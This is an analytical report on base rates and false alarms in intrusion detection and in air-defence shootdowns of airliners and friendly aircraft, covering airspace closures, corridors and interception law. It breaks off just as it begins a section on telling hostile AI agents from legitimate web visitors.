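Axelsson assumed that one security officer, probably with other duties, would read the site's alarms. Studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested to him that most operators would lose all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. A detector with a high false-alarm rate therefore also causes misses, because operators ignore its correct alarms.

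He then compared his target with published tests. Detectors that flagged unusual behaviour had false-alarm rates at least ten times his target. Some detectors that looked for signs of known attacks came close to the target, but their best results came partly from simulated traffic, and their detection rates fell sharply on new kinds of attack.

Axelsson said that the numbers describing the site were his own assumptions. He also assumed that an intrusion shows up in a single event of ten records, but an intruder who stays for weeks leaves many more traces, which a detector could combine over time. Even so, Erbacher (2022) wrote in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the general problem remained and that people in the field still lacked a clear idea of how low a false-alarm rate has to be.

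### Can cheap checks filter the alarms?

The main reply to Axelsson is that an alarm need not be the final decision. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that produced far more false alarms than its developers had expected. They attributed this to the base rate, but argued against tightening the detector further to reduce false alarms, because it would then miss more attacks. They preferred to have analysts review the alarms.

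Repeated checks can make an alarm much more likely to be right if their errors are independent. In the example of 10 million objects with ten threats, the first detector raises about 100,000 false alarms. A second, independent check with the same error rates cuts these to 1,000, and a third cuts them to 10. All three checks flag nine or ten of the threats, so about half the remaining alarms are right. The second check applies to only about 1% of the traffic and the third to about 0.01%, so they can be slower or more expensive than the first. The second should still be automatic, because an analyst spending one minute on each of 100,000 alarms would need about 1,700 hours.

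In the scanner study, the test flagged 33 harmless computers in one day's records from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Three were responding to connections that the laboratory's own machines had started, so a check for earlier contact would have cleared them. Another 29 were web crawlers and proxies. A web crawler is harmless, but it goes through a site trying addresses, which is the behaviour the detector looks for. Repeating the test, or adding another based on the same behaviour, cannot clear it. A defender needs some other kind of information, such as who runs the crawler.

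Of the computers the test flagged, 99.8% were hostile or probably hostile. The share was that high partly because hostile computers outnumbered harmless ones by five to one among those the test could judge. That ratio comes from the researchers' classification, which relied in part on the same pattern of failed connections. The test flagged 1.2% of the harmless computers. If only one computer in 10,000 had been hostile, fewer than 1% of the alarms would have been right at the same error rates.

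Follow-up checks also take time, and some attacks leave little of it. Worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, had infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within minutes. *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections* (Schechter, Jung and Berger, 2004) combines Wald's test with a limit on how fast a computer can make new connections, so that an infected machine does less damage while the evidence accumulates.

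Under the firing rule, slowing a suspicious computer for a few seconds is sensible even when most alarms are false, because the delay does very little harm if the computer is harmless. If missing a real threat is 10,000 times as bad as that delay, the threshold for acting is about 0.01%, so an alarm with a 1% chance of being right justifies slowing the computer. If a missile were the only response to the same alarm, the crew should not fire unless it considers missing a real threat at least 99 times as bad as shooting down an airliner.

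## Did crowded skies cause these shootdowns?

Dense civil traffic explains the three losses poorly, and several other shootdowns even less well. The common view that air defence crews could not pick out threats among so many aircraft is plausible, because heavier traffic produces more false alarms.

### The three losses side by side

| | Iran Air 655 (1988) | Malaysia Airlines 17 (2014) | Ukraine International 752 (2020) |
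|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic nearby | Busy airways, plus military aircraft from several countries | Three other civil aircraft, the nearest 33 km away | No other departure from the airport for 33 minutes |
| Expectation of attack | Gun battle under way, warnings of an attack that weekend | Air strikes on separatist forces the day before | Repeated warnings of cruise missiles |
| Identification data | Stray military transponder reply, false reports of a descent | Probably one launcher's radar and little else | Display turned by 105° |
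| Link to command | Working | Unknown | Failed, according to Iran |
| Time from detection to launch | About seven minutes | Unknown | 43 seconds |
| Airspace | Open | Open above 32,000 feet | Open |

The shootdowns differ most in how much traffic was nearby. Only the Vincennes was operating among busy airways, and even there the aircraft that confused the crew were probably military. The Mode II reply most likely came from a warplane on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and the descending aircraft the crew reported may have been an American A-6. Civil traffic did make the crew's job harder in one way, because Iraqi warplanes had used the same airways and the crew could not assume that a contact in one was civilian.

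Other American crews coped with that traffic. The crew of USS Sides was watching the same sky, under less pressure, and its captain judged the contact harmless. Commercial routes covered at least half of the Gulf's navigable water, yet American ships there challenged airliners by radio only twice in the month before the shootdown. Their crews must have recognised nearly all the airliners they saw without calling them.

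All three crews expected enemy aircraft or missiles and had wrong or incomplete identification data. The airspace was also open each time, but that explains less than it seems to, because an airliner has to be flying in an area to be shot down there.

Time and communications distinguish the cases less clearly. The operator near Tehran had 43 seconds and no answer from his coordination centre, which may be enough to explain why he did not check further. The crew of the Vincennes had several minutes and a working link to headquarters in Bahrain, but the link did not help because headquarters was relying on the ship's reports, which contained mistakes.

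### Airliners in quieter skies

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines 007, a Boeing 747 flying from Anchorage to Seoul, and killed all 269 people on board. The crew had left the autopilot holding a constant compass heading, so the aircraft drifted more than 300 nautical miles off its route and crossed Kamchatka and Sakhalin. Almost no other aircraft were nearby apart from the fighters sent after it.

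An American RC-135 reconnaissance plane had been flying off Kamchatka earlier that night, and the Soviet air defence command concluded that the airliner was another one. ICAO's second inquiry, which had the flight recorders Russia had released, found that the command had not made exhaustive efforts to check. It had more than two hours to do so. Gennady Osipovich, the pilot who fired, said years later that he had seen two rows of windows and recognised a civil type of aircraft. His controllers did not ask him about this, and he did not tell them.

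The Soviet command had plenty of time, a working radio link to its fighter pilot and hardly any traffic to sort through. But it also had a firm expectation and a wrong identification that nobody revisited. The empty sky probably increased the danger to the airliner, because no civil flight was supposed to be there. The only urgency came at the end, when the airliner was about to leave Soviet airspace and the chance to shoot was disappearing.

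Siberia Airlines 1812, a Tu-154 flying from Tel Aviv to Novosibirsk, is a different kind of case because the missile that hit it was fired at a target drone. On 4 October 2001, during an exercise in Crimea, Ukrainian forces launched a long-range S-200 that flew past the drones and hit the airliner over the Black Sea, about 250 kilometres from the launch site. All 78 people on board died.

An S-200 missile, like a Buk missile, steers towards the reflection of a radar beam sent from the ground. In the usual reconstruction, another missile had already destroyed the drone, and the S-200 picked up the reflection from the airliner further along the beam. The missile crew was not expecting an attack and never judged the airliner to be hostile, so it did not mistake harmless traffic for a threat. Crowded skies were not necessary either, since a single airliner further along the beam was enough. Ukraine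 at first denied responsibility and later paid compensation to the victims' families.

The most recent airliner case is still partly unexplained. On 25 December 2024, Azerbaijan Airlines 8243, an Embraer 190, was flying from Baku to Grozny in southern Russia. *Kazakh investigation into Aktau plane crash concludes external objects caused disaster* (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2025) reports that something struck the plane twice in quick succession at 05:13 GMT, when it was about to land. The pilots flew it across the Caspian Sea, but it crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board.

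President Putin apologised to Azerbaijan's president three days later and said that Russian air defences had been repelling Ukrainian drones around Grozny while the airliner was trying to land (Fortune, 2024). According to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, he said in October 2025 that two missiles had exploded several metres from the aircraft, and he blamed a Ukrainian drone in the area and a "technical malfunction" of the air defence system. Two months later Russia closed its criminal case without holding anyone accountable.

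Both governments' current official position dates from 15 April 2026. The *Joint Statement* (2026) from Azerbaijan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs attributes the crash to "the unintended operation of an air defense system" in Russian airspace and announces a settlement that includes compensation.

Kazakhstan, which is leading the accident investigation, has been more cautious. Its commission said in an interim statement in December 2025, quoted in Tengrinews' *AZAL plane crash near Aktau*, that warhead fragments had presumably caused the damage but that it could not establish what they belonged to. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Releases Interim Findings on Azerbaijan Airlines Crash* (2025) reports that tests found no trace of explosives on the metal. A working group of the commission is reviewing how the authorities and the airline assessed the risk of flying near a conflict, and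 how civil and military controllers coordinated. Kazakhstan does not seem to have published a final report yet.

"Unintended operation" could mean that a launcher fired without an order, that a missile left its intended target for another, or that faulty equipment misled a launch crew. The second would resemble the loss of the Siberian airliner, and only the third would resemble what happened near Tehran. Neither government has said which it was. In both Grozny and Tehran, an air defence force was on alert beside an airport that was still handling flights.

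### Crews that fired on their own side

Encrypted friend-or-foe equipment lets aircraft identify themselves to a military system. It no doubt prevents many mistakes, but it has failed at critical moments, which suggests that airliners' lack of it does not fully explain these shootdowns.

Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Brookings reports that the battery that hit the Tornado was still waiting for its communications equipment from the United States and could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the battery therefore lacked the widest possible picture of the airspace. The Patriot system classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and recommended firing, and the operator approved without independently checking the information.

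More is known about the USS Gettysburg shootdown because the US Navy published its inquiry in December 2025. Just before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the cruiser fired at two F/A-18s coming in to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman. The first missile hit one jet, whose crew ejected. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet.

The crew mistook the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile like those the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had been firing at the Navy. Seck writes that observers on Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, and that the ship had tagged the two jets "unknown". Link 16, the data network that shows ships where friendly aircraft are, had been down for about three hours that evening.

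TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives a longer list of faults:

- The friend-or-foe equipment was failing intermittently, and the sailors on watch did not know it.
- A helicopter was landing on the cruiser, so the crew had reduced the coverage of its main radar until shortly before the launches.
- The radar plane overhead had problems with its own radar.
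- The cruiser had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen.
- The Houthis struck back earlier than the crew expected.

Despite these faults, the Navy's investigators judged that the captain's decision was wrong on the information available to him. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that they also criticized the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary of the findings stressed poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that subordinates did not press their doubts on the captain.

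The density explanation fits Gettysburg especially poorly. The crew fired partly because it thought fewer friendly aircraft were in the air than there actually were. Anyone who believes that every friendly aircraft has landed will treat the next contact as an enemy, even if the radar is working.

Less is known about the three American F-15Es that went down over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March 2026. All six crew members ejected safely. That day, the American command for the Middle East blamed Kuwaiti air defences, which were facing Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones at the time (CENTCOM, 2026, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait*).

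TWZ (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles, although most people first assumed that a ground battery was responsible. If the report is right, the pilot might have been able to identify the target aircraft by eye. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) notes that both types of aircraft carry friend-or-foe equipment, and that standard Western procedure is to identify an aircraft visually when other means fail.

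In June, Iranian state television interviewed pilots who said they had bombed an American base in Kuwait on the day of the shootdowns and that the confusion had led to them. *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) reports this claim and notes that the account of the Kuwaiti F/A-18 was still uncorroborated. By September, the Congressional Research Service listed all three jets as friendly-fire losses, according to *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026). CENTCOM said in March that it would release more information as it became available, but no findings on the cause seem to have been published.

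The F-16 lost near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 belongs to the same group. CENTCOM said it went down after drone and missile attacks on ships and American forces. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reports that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet.

Heavy friendly or civil traffic was clearly present in only two of these cases, over the Gulf in 1988 and Iraq in 2003. In every case except the Siberian airliner, the people with the weapons were expecting an attack or an intruder. Wherever investigators have established what the crew knew, identification data was wrong or missing. Broken communication with command was less common.

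### How rare are these mistakes?

That tally has a serious weakness because it includes only shootdowns. Crews on alert expect attacks every day, and equipment often fails, usually without anyone firing on a harmless aircraft. Measuring how much each factor adds to the danger would require counting the flights that passed safely under the same conditions, and nobody appears to have done this for civil aviation.

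In six well-known cases since 1980, leaving aside shoulder-fired missiles, air defence weapons or fighters brought down a jet airliner on an international flight. These are the three main cases and the Korean, Siberian and Azerbaijani flights, and 1,149 people died in them. Airlines have made very roughly a billion flights in that time, so the rate is about six per billion. Most of those flights never came near an active launcher, so the rate is a poor guide to the risk near one.

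Local figures are more relevant but still hard to interpret. On 17 July 2014, 160 airliners crossed eastern Ukraine before the remaining airspace closed, and the Buk crew hit one. That rate of one in 160 is a poor guide to the general risk because the day is studied only because of the shootdown. The launcher was also there for less than a day, so many of the 160 were never in danger from it. On the morning of the Tehran shootdown, eight airliners left the airport safely after Iran had attacked the American bases, and most of the 21 flights that landed that morning may also have passed near launchers.

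Military records are a little better. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the first 30 days of the 2003 war, and Patriots shot down two aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties. Yet Patriot crews engaged only nine Iraqi missiles in that period, so about two of their eleven engagements were against friendly aircraft. The risk to a pilot on any one sortie was therefore small, but someone deciding whether to trust the next alarm needs the share of engagements that were mistakes, which makes the system look dangerous.

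Seck reports that the Houthis had tried to attack American naval forces in the Red Sea more than 200 times by the time of the Gettysburg incident. That incident is the only known loss of a crewed friendly aircraft to a ship's missile in the campaign. But comparing this mistake with the number of attacks leaves out how many friendly flights ships tracked and did not fire on.

Comparing the number of shootdowns in busy and quiet skies can mislead without counts of the flights in each. Suppose nine in ten flights near active air defences are in busy skies, and half of all shootdowns happen there. The one flight in ten in a quiet sky would account for the other half, so each of those flights would be nine times as likely to be shot down as a flight in a busy sky, even though the equal split might suggest that traffic makes no difference.

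The Soviet record offers some slight evidence that a stray airliner can be in more danger where traffic is sparse. Few airliners ever strayed deep into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters forced down an American charter jet in the Kuril Islands in 1968, fired on a Korean airliner near Murmansk in 1978, killing two passengers, and destroyed Flight 007 in 1983. These are only the famous cases, but the risk to an airliner that strayed there was plainly far higher than to one in the crowded Gulf, because the Soviet command expected no harmless aircraft there and treated an unexpected one as a spy plane or an attacker.

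Eleven incidents are too few to separate six factors that tend to occur together. An alert, for example, leads crews to expect an attack, overloads communications and shortens the time crews think they have. The evidence is also uneven. Investigators had data tapes from the Vincennes, but nobody has identified the Buk crew, and Iran has kept its launcher's recorders from outsiders. A factor marked "unknown" in the table may still have been present.

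### The case for density

The 2003 war is the best evidence that traffic matters. Brookings blames the errors partly on the difficulty of picking out real targets among so many friendly aircraft, which flew about 4,000 sorties for each enemy missile. This seems right. Faulty classifications, failed friend-or-foe replies and missing radios produced the errors, but the number of flights made it much more likely that an error would kill someone.

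Those who blame density can also argue that the share of harmless traffic matters more than the number of aircraft. There were only four civil aircraft around Malaysia Airlines 17, but no military ones, so a crew that fired at whatever it saw at 33,000 feet was almost certain to hit an airliner. On this view, the crew's error was to ignore the base rate, and the error killed 298 people because the traffic was civil.

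This is a good argument about why the victims were civilians, but it does not show that the crew was overwhelmed. A crew with four aircraft to identify could have asked someone with access to civil radar what they were. A list of the flights in the area would have helped the crew more than lighter traffic, unless the airspace had been completely closed to airliners.

A third reply is that crowded skies give attackers cover, as the Gulf's airways did for Iraqi warplanes. Heavy traffic then makes the evidence itself less reliable, so even a well-informed crew has trouble identifying aircraft. This probably matters most where an enemy imitates airliners. It has little bearing on eastern Ukraine or Tehran, where as far as anyone knows no attacker was hiding among the airliners.

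Closing the airspace to airliners would have saved all three flights whichever explanation is right, so we cannot use that fact to decide between them.

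## How do air defences and airliners share the same sky?

Closing airspace removes the airliners that air defence crews could hit by mistake, but it also stops air travel, so most states keep some of their airspace open. They then need ways to tell crews which aircraft to expect and to check any others.

### Closing the sky

Only the state that manages a stretch of airspace can close it to everyone. Other governments can bar their own airlines from it, and airlines can choose to stay away.

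Ukraine has gone furthest to keep airliners away from air defences. It closed its airspace to civil flights on 24 February 2022, the day of Russia's full-scale invasion, and has kept it closed. Nobody has shot down an airliner over Ukraine since, although far more missiles are flying there than in 2014. Travellers have to make long journeys by road and rail to airports in neighbouring countries. Russia closes individual airports temporarily when drones approach, which works only if the closure comes in time. Azerbaijan Airlines 8243 was trying to land at Grozny in December 2024 when something struck it.

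Closing airspace also makes a crew's alarms more believable, because few harmless aircraft are left to cause false ones. But it increases the danger to any civil aircraft that strays in, as Korean Air Lines 007 did in 1983.

Airspace closures may come too late to protect flights. On 1 October 2024, an Air France flight from Paris to Dubai was crossing Iraq when Iran fired ballistic missiles at Israel. *Air France flight nearly hit during Iranian attack on Israel* (Shtrauchler, 2024) cites a report by the German newspaper Bild that the plane probably flew close to the missiles' path. Iraq closed its airspace about an hour after the attack.

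### Corridors

A corridor is a narrow route with set heights and directions, which a state publishes to airlines and shares with its air defence units. An aircraft that keeps to a corridor is probably an airliner, but the units need to find out why an aircraft is approaching from anywhere else.

The United Arab Emirates built a network of air corridors while under attack in 2026. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, Iran fired back at several Gulf states. It attacked the UAE more than 3,000 times with ballistic missiles and drones, according to Aviation Week's *UAE Shares ‘Best Practice’ On Keeping Airspace Open During Conflict*. The UAE used an emergency plan to turn all its airspace into military airspace, and civil controllers then negotiated parts of it back.

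| Date in 2026 | Flights in UAE airspace that day |
|---|---|
| 27 February | 3,078 |
| 28 February | 1,238 |
| 1 March | 29 |
| 3 March | 290 |
| 16 March | 662 |
| 19 April | 1,418 |
| 24 May | About 2,000 |

Most of these counts come from ICAO's *Lessons Learned from Managing Airspace Operations During Regional Geopolitical Disruptions*, a presentation on the UAE's experience. At the worst point, 11 to 15% of the airspace was usable, and most traffic squeezed into a corridor in the east and south-east. Planners added holding areas where aircraft could circle during an attack. The presentation also puts traffic in the first days at about a third of normal, which is hard to reconcile with 29 flights on 1 March and 290 on 3 March.

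Ahmed Al Jallaf, who runs air navigation at the UAE's civil aviation authority, told Aviation Week that his staff used to request a piece of airspace from the military and wait for an answer. He said they now first ask what the military's problem is, then offer options it could accept.

Al Jallaf said the UAE never fully closed its airspace. But Alashray (2026) reported for Reuters that the authority announced a temporary closure on 17 March during an Iranian attack and lifted it the same day. Safe Airspace's *United Arab Emirates*, a page of warnings for airlines, records several closures and reopenings between February and July.

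Corridors concentrate the remaining traffic in less airspace. Simulations showed that UAE controllers had a heavier workload than expected from the number of aircraft, because streams of traffic crossed and several airports fed the same routes. Managers redrew the control sectors and moved staff from the idle west and north to the congested east.

An attacker can also follow a corridor, as Iraqi warplanes did over the Gulf in the 1980s. A corridor helps a crew only if the crew's display is right. When a Tor crew shot down Flight 752 near Tehran in 2020, the launcher's display was off by 105°. If it had shown civil corridors, the airliner would have appeared well outside its own and looked more suspicious. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, suggests that showing the corridors might have saved the flight, but that would have worked only if the operator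 had noticed that every departure appeared to be in the wrong place.

### Was any airliner hit in the 2026 war?

Nobody seems to have hit an airliner in flight. Safe Airspace's list of major events in the UAE has no such case, but it includes injuries in Abu Dhabi from the debris of intercepted drones. On the first day of the war, an Iranian drone struck Terminal 3 at Dubai airport, according to One Mile at a Time's *Dubai Airport (DXB) Struck By Iranian Drone, With Injuries & Damage*.

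That record is encouraging, but it covers few flights. If n flights pass without a hit, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. Judging by published counts, roughly 30,000 flights used UAE airspace between 1 March and the ceasefire of 8 April. The true risk could therefore have been as high as one in 10,000, which is higher than the one in 20,000 risk that Patriot batteries posed to coalition sorties over Iraq in 2003.

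Keeping airliners on the ground, the simplest precaution, may have done as much to protect them as the corridors. On 4 May, Iran fired on the UAE again, two days after the country had lifted its last restrictions. A Euronews (2026) reporter was on an Emirates A380 at Heathrow, about to take off for the Gulf, when the airline's operations centre told the captain to hold. The aircraft returned to its stand. The passengers were delayed by some hours, but air defence crews in the Gulf did not have to identify their aircraft.

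### Flight plans, codes and telephone lines

Before an international flight, the airline files a plan with the route and times, and controllers assign a transponder code. An air defence crew that has both can check whether a contact is in the right place at the right time with the right code. A contact that matches is much more likely to be the expected airliner than one that only replies in Mode III. The check takes little extra work, since airlines file the plans anyway, but delays and poor distribution of the plans make it less reliable. Iran Air 655 was on a list aboard Vincennes, but the man who looked at the list missed it.

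Israel also requires pilots to know a code. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli aviation security procedures prompted by flydubai attempted hijacking*, every inbound pilot must identify the aircraft at two set distances from the border. The first is far enough out for fighters to reach an aircraft that fails the check. A wrong code or silence is usually a mistake, so Israel responds by looking more closely.

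When plans go out of date, an air defence unit needs someone who can ask a civil controller about a particular radar contact. This requires staff on duty around the clock, and the military has to reveal something about where it is operating. If it does not, even unarmed friendly aircraft can endanger airliners. In December 2025, a JetBlue flight from Curaçao, near Venezuela, stopped its climb to avoid a US Air Force refuelling tanker, and the pilot blamed the tanker for crossing the airliner's path (Rugaber, 2025).

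The ICAO presentation calls trust and constant communication with the military "the single point of failure or success". This reliance is a weakness because communication can fail. In 2020, according to Iran, the Tor operator's call did not get through.

### Weapons hold, tight and free

A headquarters can also limit what its crews may shoot at, for a given area and time. NATO armies and several others use three standard orders to do this.

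| Order | What a crew may fire at | An airliner nobody has identified |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a direct order | Safe unless the crew feels threatened |
| Weapons tight | Only what it has positively identified as hostile | Safe unless the crew misidentifies it |
| Weapons free | Anything it has not positively identified as friendly | A permitted target |

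These orders set how much evidence a crew needs before firing, but they add no evidence about the contact itself. A commander chooses that level in advance, with more time to think than the crew will have. The stricter orders let some attackers through. "Weapons free" is suitable only where there are no airliners, because an airliner cannot prove that it is friendly.

Even under the strictest order, "weapons hold", a crew may fire in self-defence. Captain Rogers fired at Iran Air 655 because he believed it was about to attack his ship, and "weapons hold" would not have forbidden that. A crew can also fire against orders unless the equipment is built to prevent it. The Tor operator needed permission to fire, but his launcher could fire without it.

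The Cove argues that automatic firing modes, which engage whatever meets preset criteria, might have classified both airliners correctly. This seems doubtful for the Tehran flight, because an automatic mode would have used the same misaligned radar picture.

### Rocket defences beside an airport

Iron Dome protects Ben Gurion airport near Tel Aviv from short-range rockets. It tracks a rocket's arc by radar, computes where it will land, and fires if that point needs protecting. An airliner does not fly like a falling rocket, so the system can react in seconds with little risk of confusing the two. Cruise missiles and drones, such as those the crews at Grozny were fighting, fly level as aircraft do, which removes that advantage.

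The larger concern at the airport is that a rocket will get through. In Aviation Week's *How To Keep Civil Flights Safe In Conflict Zones*, Tim Wuerfel, an Airbus captain, objects that Israel's claimed interception rate of 90% is far below what airlines and their regulators normally accept. In May 2025 a missile fired from Yemen got past Israel's longer-range defences and landed near the terminal, and many foreign airlines suspended their flights.

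### Sending a fighter to look

A fighter pilot can fly alongside an unidentified aircraft, read its markings and signal to its pilots. No radar gives better evidence of what an aircraft is. But the state has to keep jets and crews on alert, and the fighter has to arrive in time to act. This rules out the method against a missile or a radar contact a few minutes away.

Interception worked in 2007, when four fighters met a Boeing 777 from Newark that was approaching Israel with 273 passengers and had not given the required codes. Israel National News reports that the fighters forced the airliner to change course and that its pilot then renewed contact. It also reports that an unnamed officer said they had never come closer to shooting down a civil airliner.

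A clear view of the aircraft does not guarantee a good decision. In 1973 Israeli fighters shot down a Libyan airliner that had strayed over territory Israel controlled, killing more than 100 people, according to a Fox News report on the 2007 interception. The Soviet pilot who shot down Korean Air Lines 007 had seen its rows of windows before he fired.

States can misuse interception too. In 2021 controllers used a false bomb threat to divert a Ryanair flight to Minsk, and a Belarusian MiG-29 accompanied it. The authorities there arrested a dissident journalist who was on board.

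### What the law requires

The loss of Korean Air Lines 007 led to the main legal rule, Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention, which an extraordinary assembly of ICAO's members agreed to add in May 1984. It forbids states to fire on civil aircraft in flight or to endanger the people on board when intercepting one. The text, in Latvijas Vēstnesis' *Protocol relating to an amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation*, expresses a wish to "reaffirm" the principle, so its drafters regarded the ban as existing law. The amendment came into force only in October 1998, ten years after Iran Air 655 was shot down.

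If an aircraft flies over a state's territory without permission, Article 3 bis also lets the state order it to land, and the aircraft must comply. The article does not change states' rights under the UN Charter, including the right to self-defence. Lawyers disagree about how much force self-defence permits against an airliner that a hijacker is using as a weapon.

A ban of this kind does little to prevent mistakes, because a crew that takes an airliner for a warplane does not think the ban applies. Technical guidance is meant to prevent them. After Malaysia Airlines 17, ICAO launched an online repository in 2015 where states could post warnings about conflict zones. States posted fewer and fewer, and ICAO abandoned it. ICAO's *Risk Assessment Manual for Civil Aircraft Operations Over or Near Conflict Zones* (2023) attributes this to a survey finding that the information was available elsewhere,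 while Wuerfel attributes it to states objecting to anyone else publishing hazards in their airspace. Both can be true, but if a state will not admit to a danger, the other channels will lack that warning too.

Canada started the Safer Skies Initiative after the loss of Flight 752 to close gaps in how civil aviation handles conflict zones. ICAO compared its rules with what had happened and published its analysis in 2021. That June, the Dutch Safety Board called for precautionary risk assessments and principles for when to close airspace. The third edition of ICAO's conflict-zone manual has chapters on closing and reopening airspace. Its definition of a conflict zone includes places where armed parties are only in a heightened state of tension, which would cover Tehran on the morning of 8 January 2020, when Flight 752 was shot down there.

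All of this is advice, and the state whose own forces or enemies create the danger still decides whether to close its airspace. In September, ICAO (2026) urged states to share intelligence faster and to improve military and civil coordination so that air-defence crews do not mistake airliners for targets. It is updating the manual again.

### Why states keep the sky open

Money is the most obvious reason states keep their airspace open. They collect fees from airlines that land or fly over, and their trade depends on the flights. Wuerfel adds that governments do not want to look weak. Closing the airspace can amount to admitting that the state does not control its territory or does not trust its air defences.

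Secrecy can also be a reason to keep airspace open, because closing it before an attack warns the enemy. Iran therefore had a military reason not to close Tehran's airspace before it struck the American bases in 2020. That reason disappeared once the missiles had landed, more than four hours before Flight 752 took off.

Much of the risk falls on people who have no say in where planes fly. Most of those killed on Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 were Dutch, but Ukraine decided which altitudes in its airspace were open. Airlines are supposed to assess the risk themselves, but shorter routes save them fuel and time. In autumn 2024, a Wizz Air pilot questioned an airway over Iraq, and the airline told him it was now secure and he had to fly it. Iraq closed its airspace days later, when Iran fired at Israel, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Dawn.

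Foreign regulators can warn airlines away from a country's airspace even after that country has resumed normal operations. The UAE announced the full resumption of normal operations on 2 May 2026. But in July the European Union's aviation safety agency told airlines to avoid the airspace of the UAE, Qatar and the Gulf, according to *Flying via the UAE?* (Gokulan, 2026).

### The flydubai flight

All these methods help to establish what an aircraft is, but on 30 September 2026 Israel already knew what flydubai flight 1073 was. The scheduled service from Dubai to Tel Aviv, with more than 170 people on board, was over Saudi Arabia at 05:21 GMT when it turned sharply and dived twice. The Straits Times' *Explainer-What do we know about flydubai flight 1073?* (2026) reports that it fell more than 16,000 feet in just over 30 seconds. The copilot had attacked and wounded the captain.

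Israel was prepared to shoot the aircraft down, two Israeli sources told CBS News' *Israel was prepared to shoot down FlyDubai plane after attack on captain* (2026). Several steps stood between that readiness and a launch, as The Jerusalem Post's *Israel was prepared to shoot down flydubai flight amid attempted hijacking* relays them:

1. The air force called the cockpit and got no answer.
2. Officials convened a standing committee and set up a command centre.
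3. Israel closed its airspace and sent up fighters.
4. If the airliner had come within a set distance, the fighters would have entered Jordanian airspace, flown as close as possible and looked into the cockpit and cabin.
5. The pilots would have reported what they saw to the air force and the committee.
6. If officials had concluded that hijackers were in control, and the aircraft had stayed silent and made no demands, the defence minister and prime minister would have made the final decision.

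Israel got as far as the third step. The airliner turned towards Saudi Arabia when it was about 400 miles from Israel, or about 45 minutes away at cruising speed, and Israel recalled its jets. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the aircraft changed course over Jordan, which would have left 25 minutes at most. Either is much longer than the 43 seconds the Tor operator took.

Israel could start this early because the first steps take little effort and are easy to undo. *The IDF order activated during the flydubai hijack attempt* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that the standing order covers route deviations, radio silence, distress signals, technical faults and medical emergencies. Most activations will therefore be false alarms. In February 2026 jets escorted a Wizz Air flight to Ben Gurion after a passenger saw a threatening message. The message was a Wi-Fi hotspot that a boy had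 named "terrorist" in Arabic, according to a television report cited in *Flight escorted by IAF into Ben Gurion after ‘security incident’; concerns unfounded* (Times of Israel, 2026). Other flights waited briefly, and everyone landed safely.

Israel could not have learned from any identification method what flight 1073 was about to do. Its flight plan, markings and registration were genuine before, during and after the attack, so they gave no evidence of what it would do. An agreed code shows that an aircraft is authorised, much as a credential does for an AI agent, but not what the person at the controls intends.

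The visual check might have misled the fighter pilots too. The captain got the cockpit door open, and passengers overpowered the copilot and tied him up with earphone cables. One passenger steadied the aircraft using what he had learned from a television programme about air crashes, and then two off-duty flydubai pilots took over and landed at Tabuk in Saudi Arabia. A fighter pilot looking in at the wrong moment could have seen blood, a crowd in the cockpit and a stranger at the controls, and mistaken the scene for a hijacking. An Israeli official said the transponder was off for nearly half an hour.

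The copilot's purpose was hard to establish even on the ground. Over three days, the official description changed from a cockpit altercation to a terrorist act (Lacsina, 2026, *From cockpit altercation to 'terrorist act'*). Israel's prime minister said the copilot was suicidal and had undergone radical indoctrination, while its ambassador to the UAE said nobody had determined a motive.

Suppose the flight had kept coming. If the person in control meant to crash it into a city, the 170 or so people on board would die anyway, and shooting it down would save N people on the ground. If not, shooting it down would kill about 170 people who might have lived. A government that counted only lives would shoot once the probability of such an attack passed 170 / (170 + N). That threshold is 50% if the crash would kill 170 people on the ground, and about 5% if it would kill 3,000.

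Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected this kind of calculation in 2006, when it struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. The judges held that the state may not kill innocent passengers to save others. They also doubted that officials on the ground could know enough about events on board to be sure the passengers were doomed. For a time, nobody in Israel could tell that the passengers on flight 1073 were not doomed.

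## Can a defender tell a hostile AI agent from a legitimate one?

Packer (2026), in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, counted 9.8 million visitors to a sample of websites over 30 days in November 2026. About one in 500 was an AI agent browsing for somebody, 44% were other bots, and a little over half were people.

The count comes from Packer's own detection service, which was two months old and had a few dozen customers. Anyone who buys bot detection probably has a bot problem, so the true shares may be lower. The service also counts only visitors that run a full web browser, so it misses AI systems that fetch a page's text without one.

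### Why the traffic figures disagree

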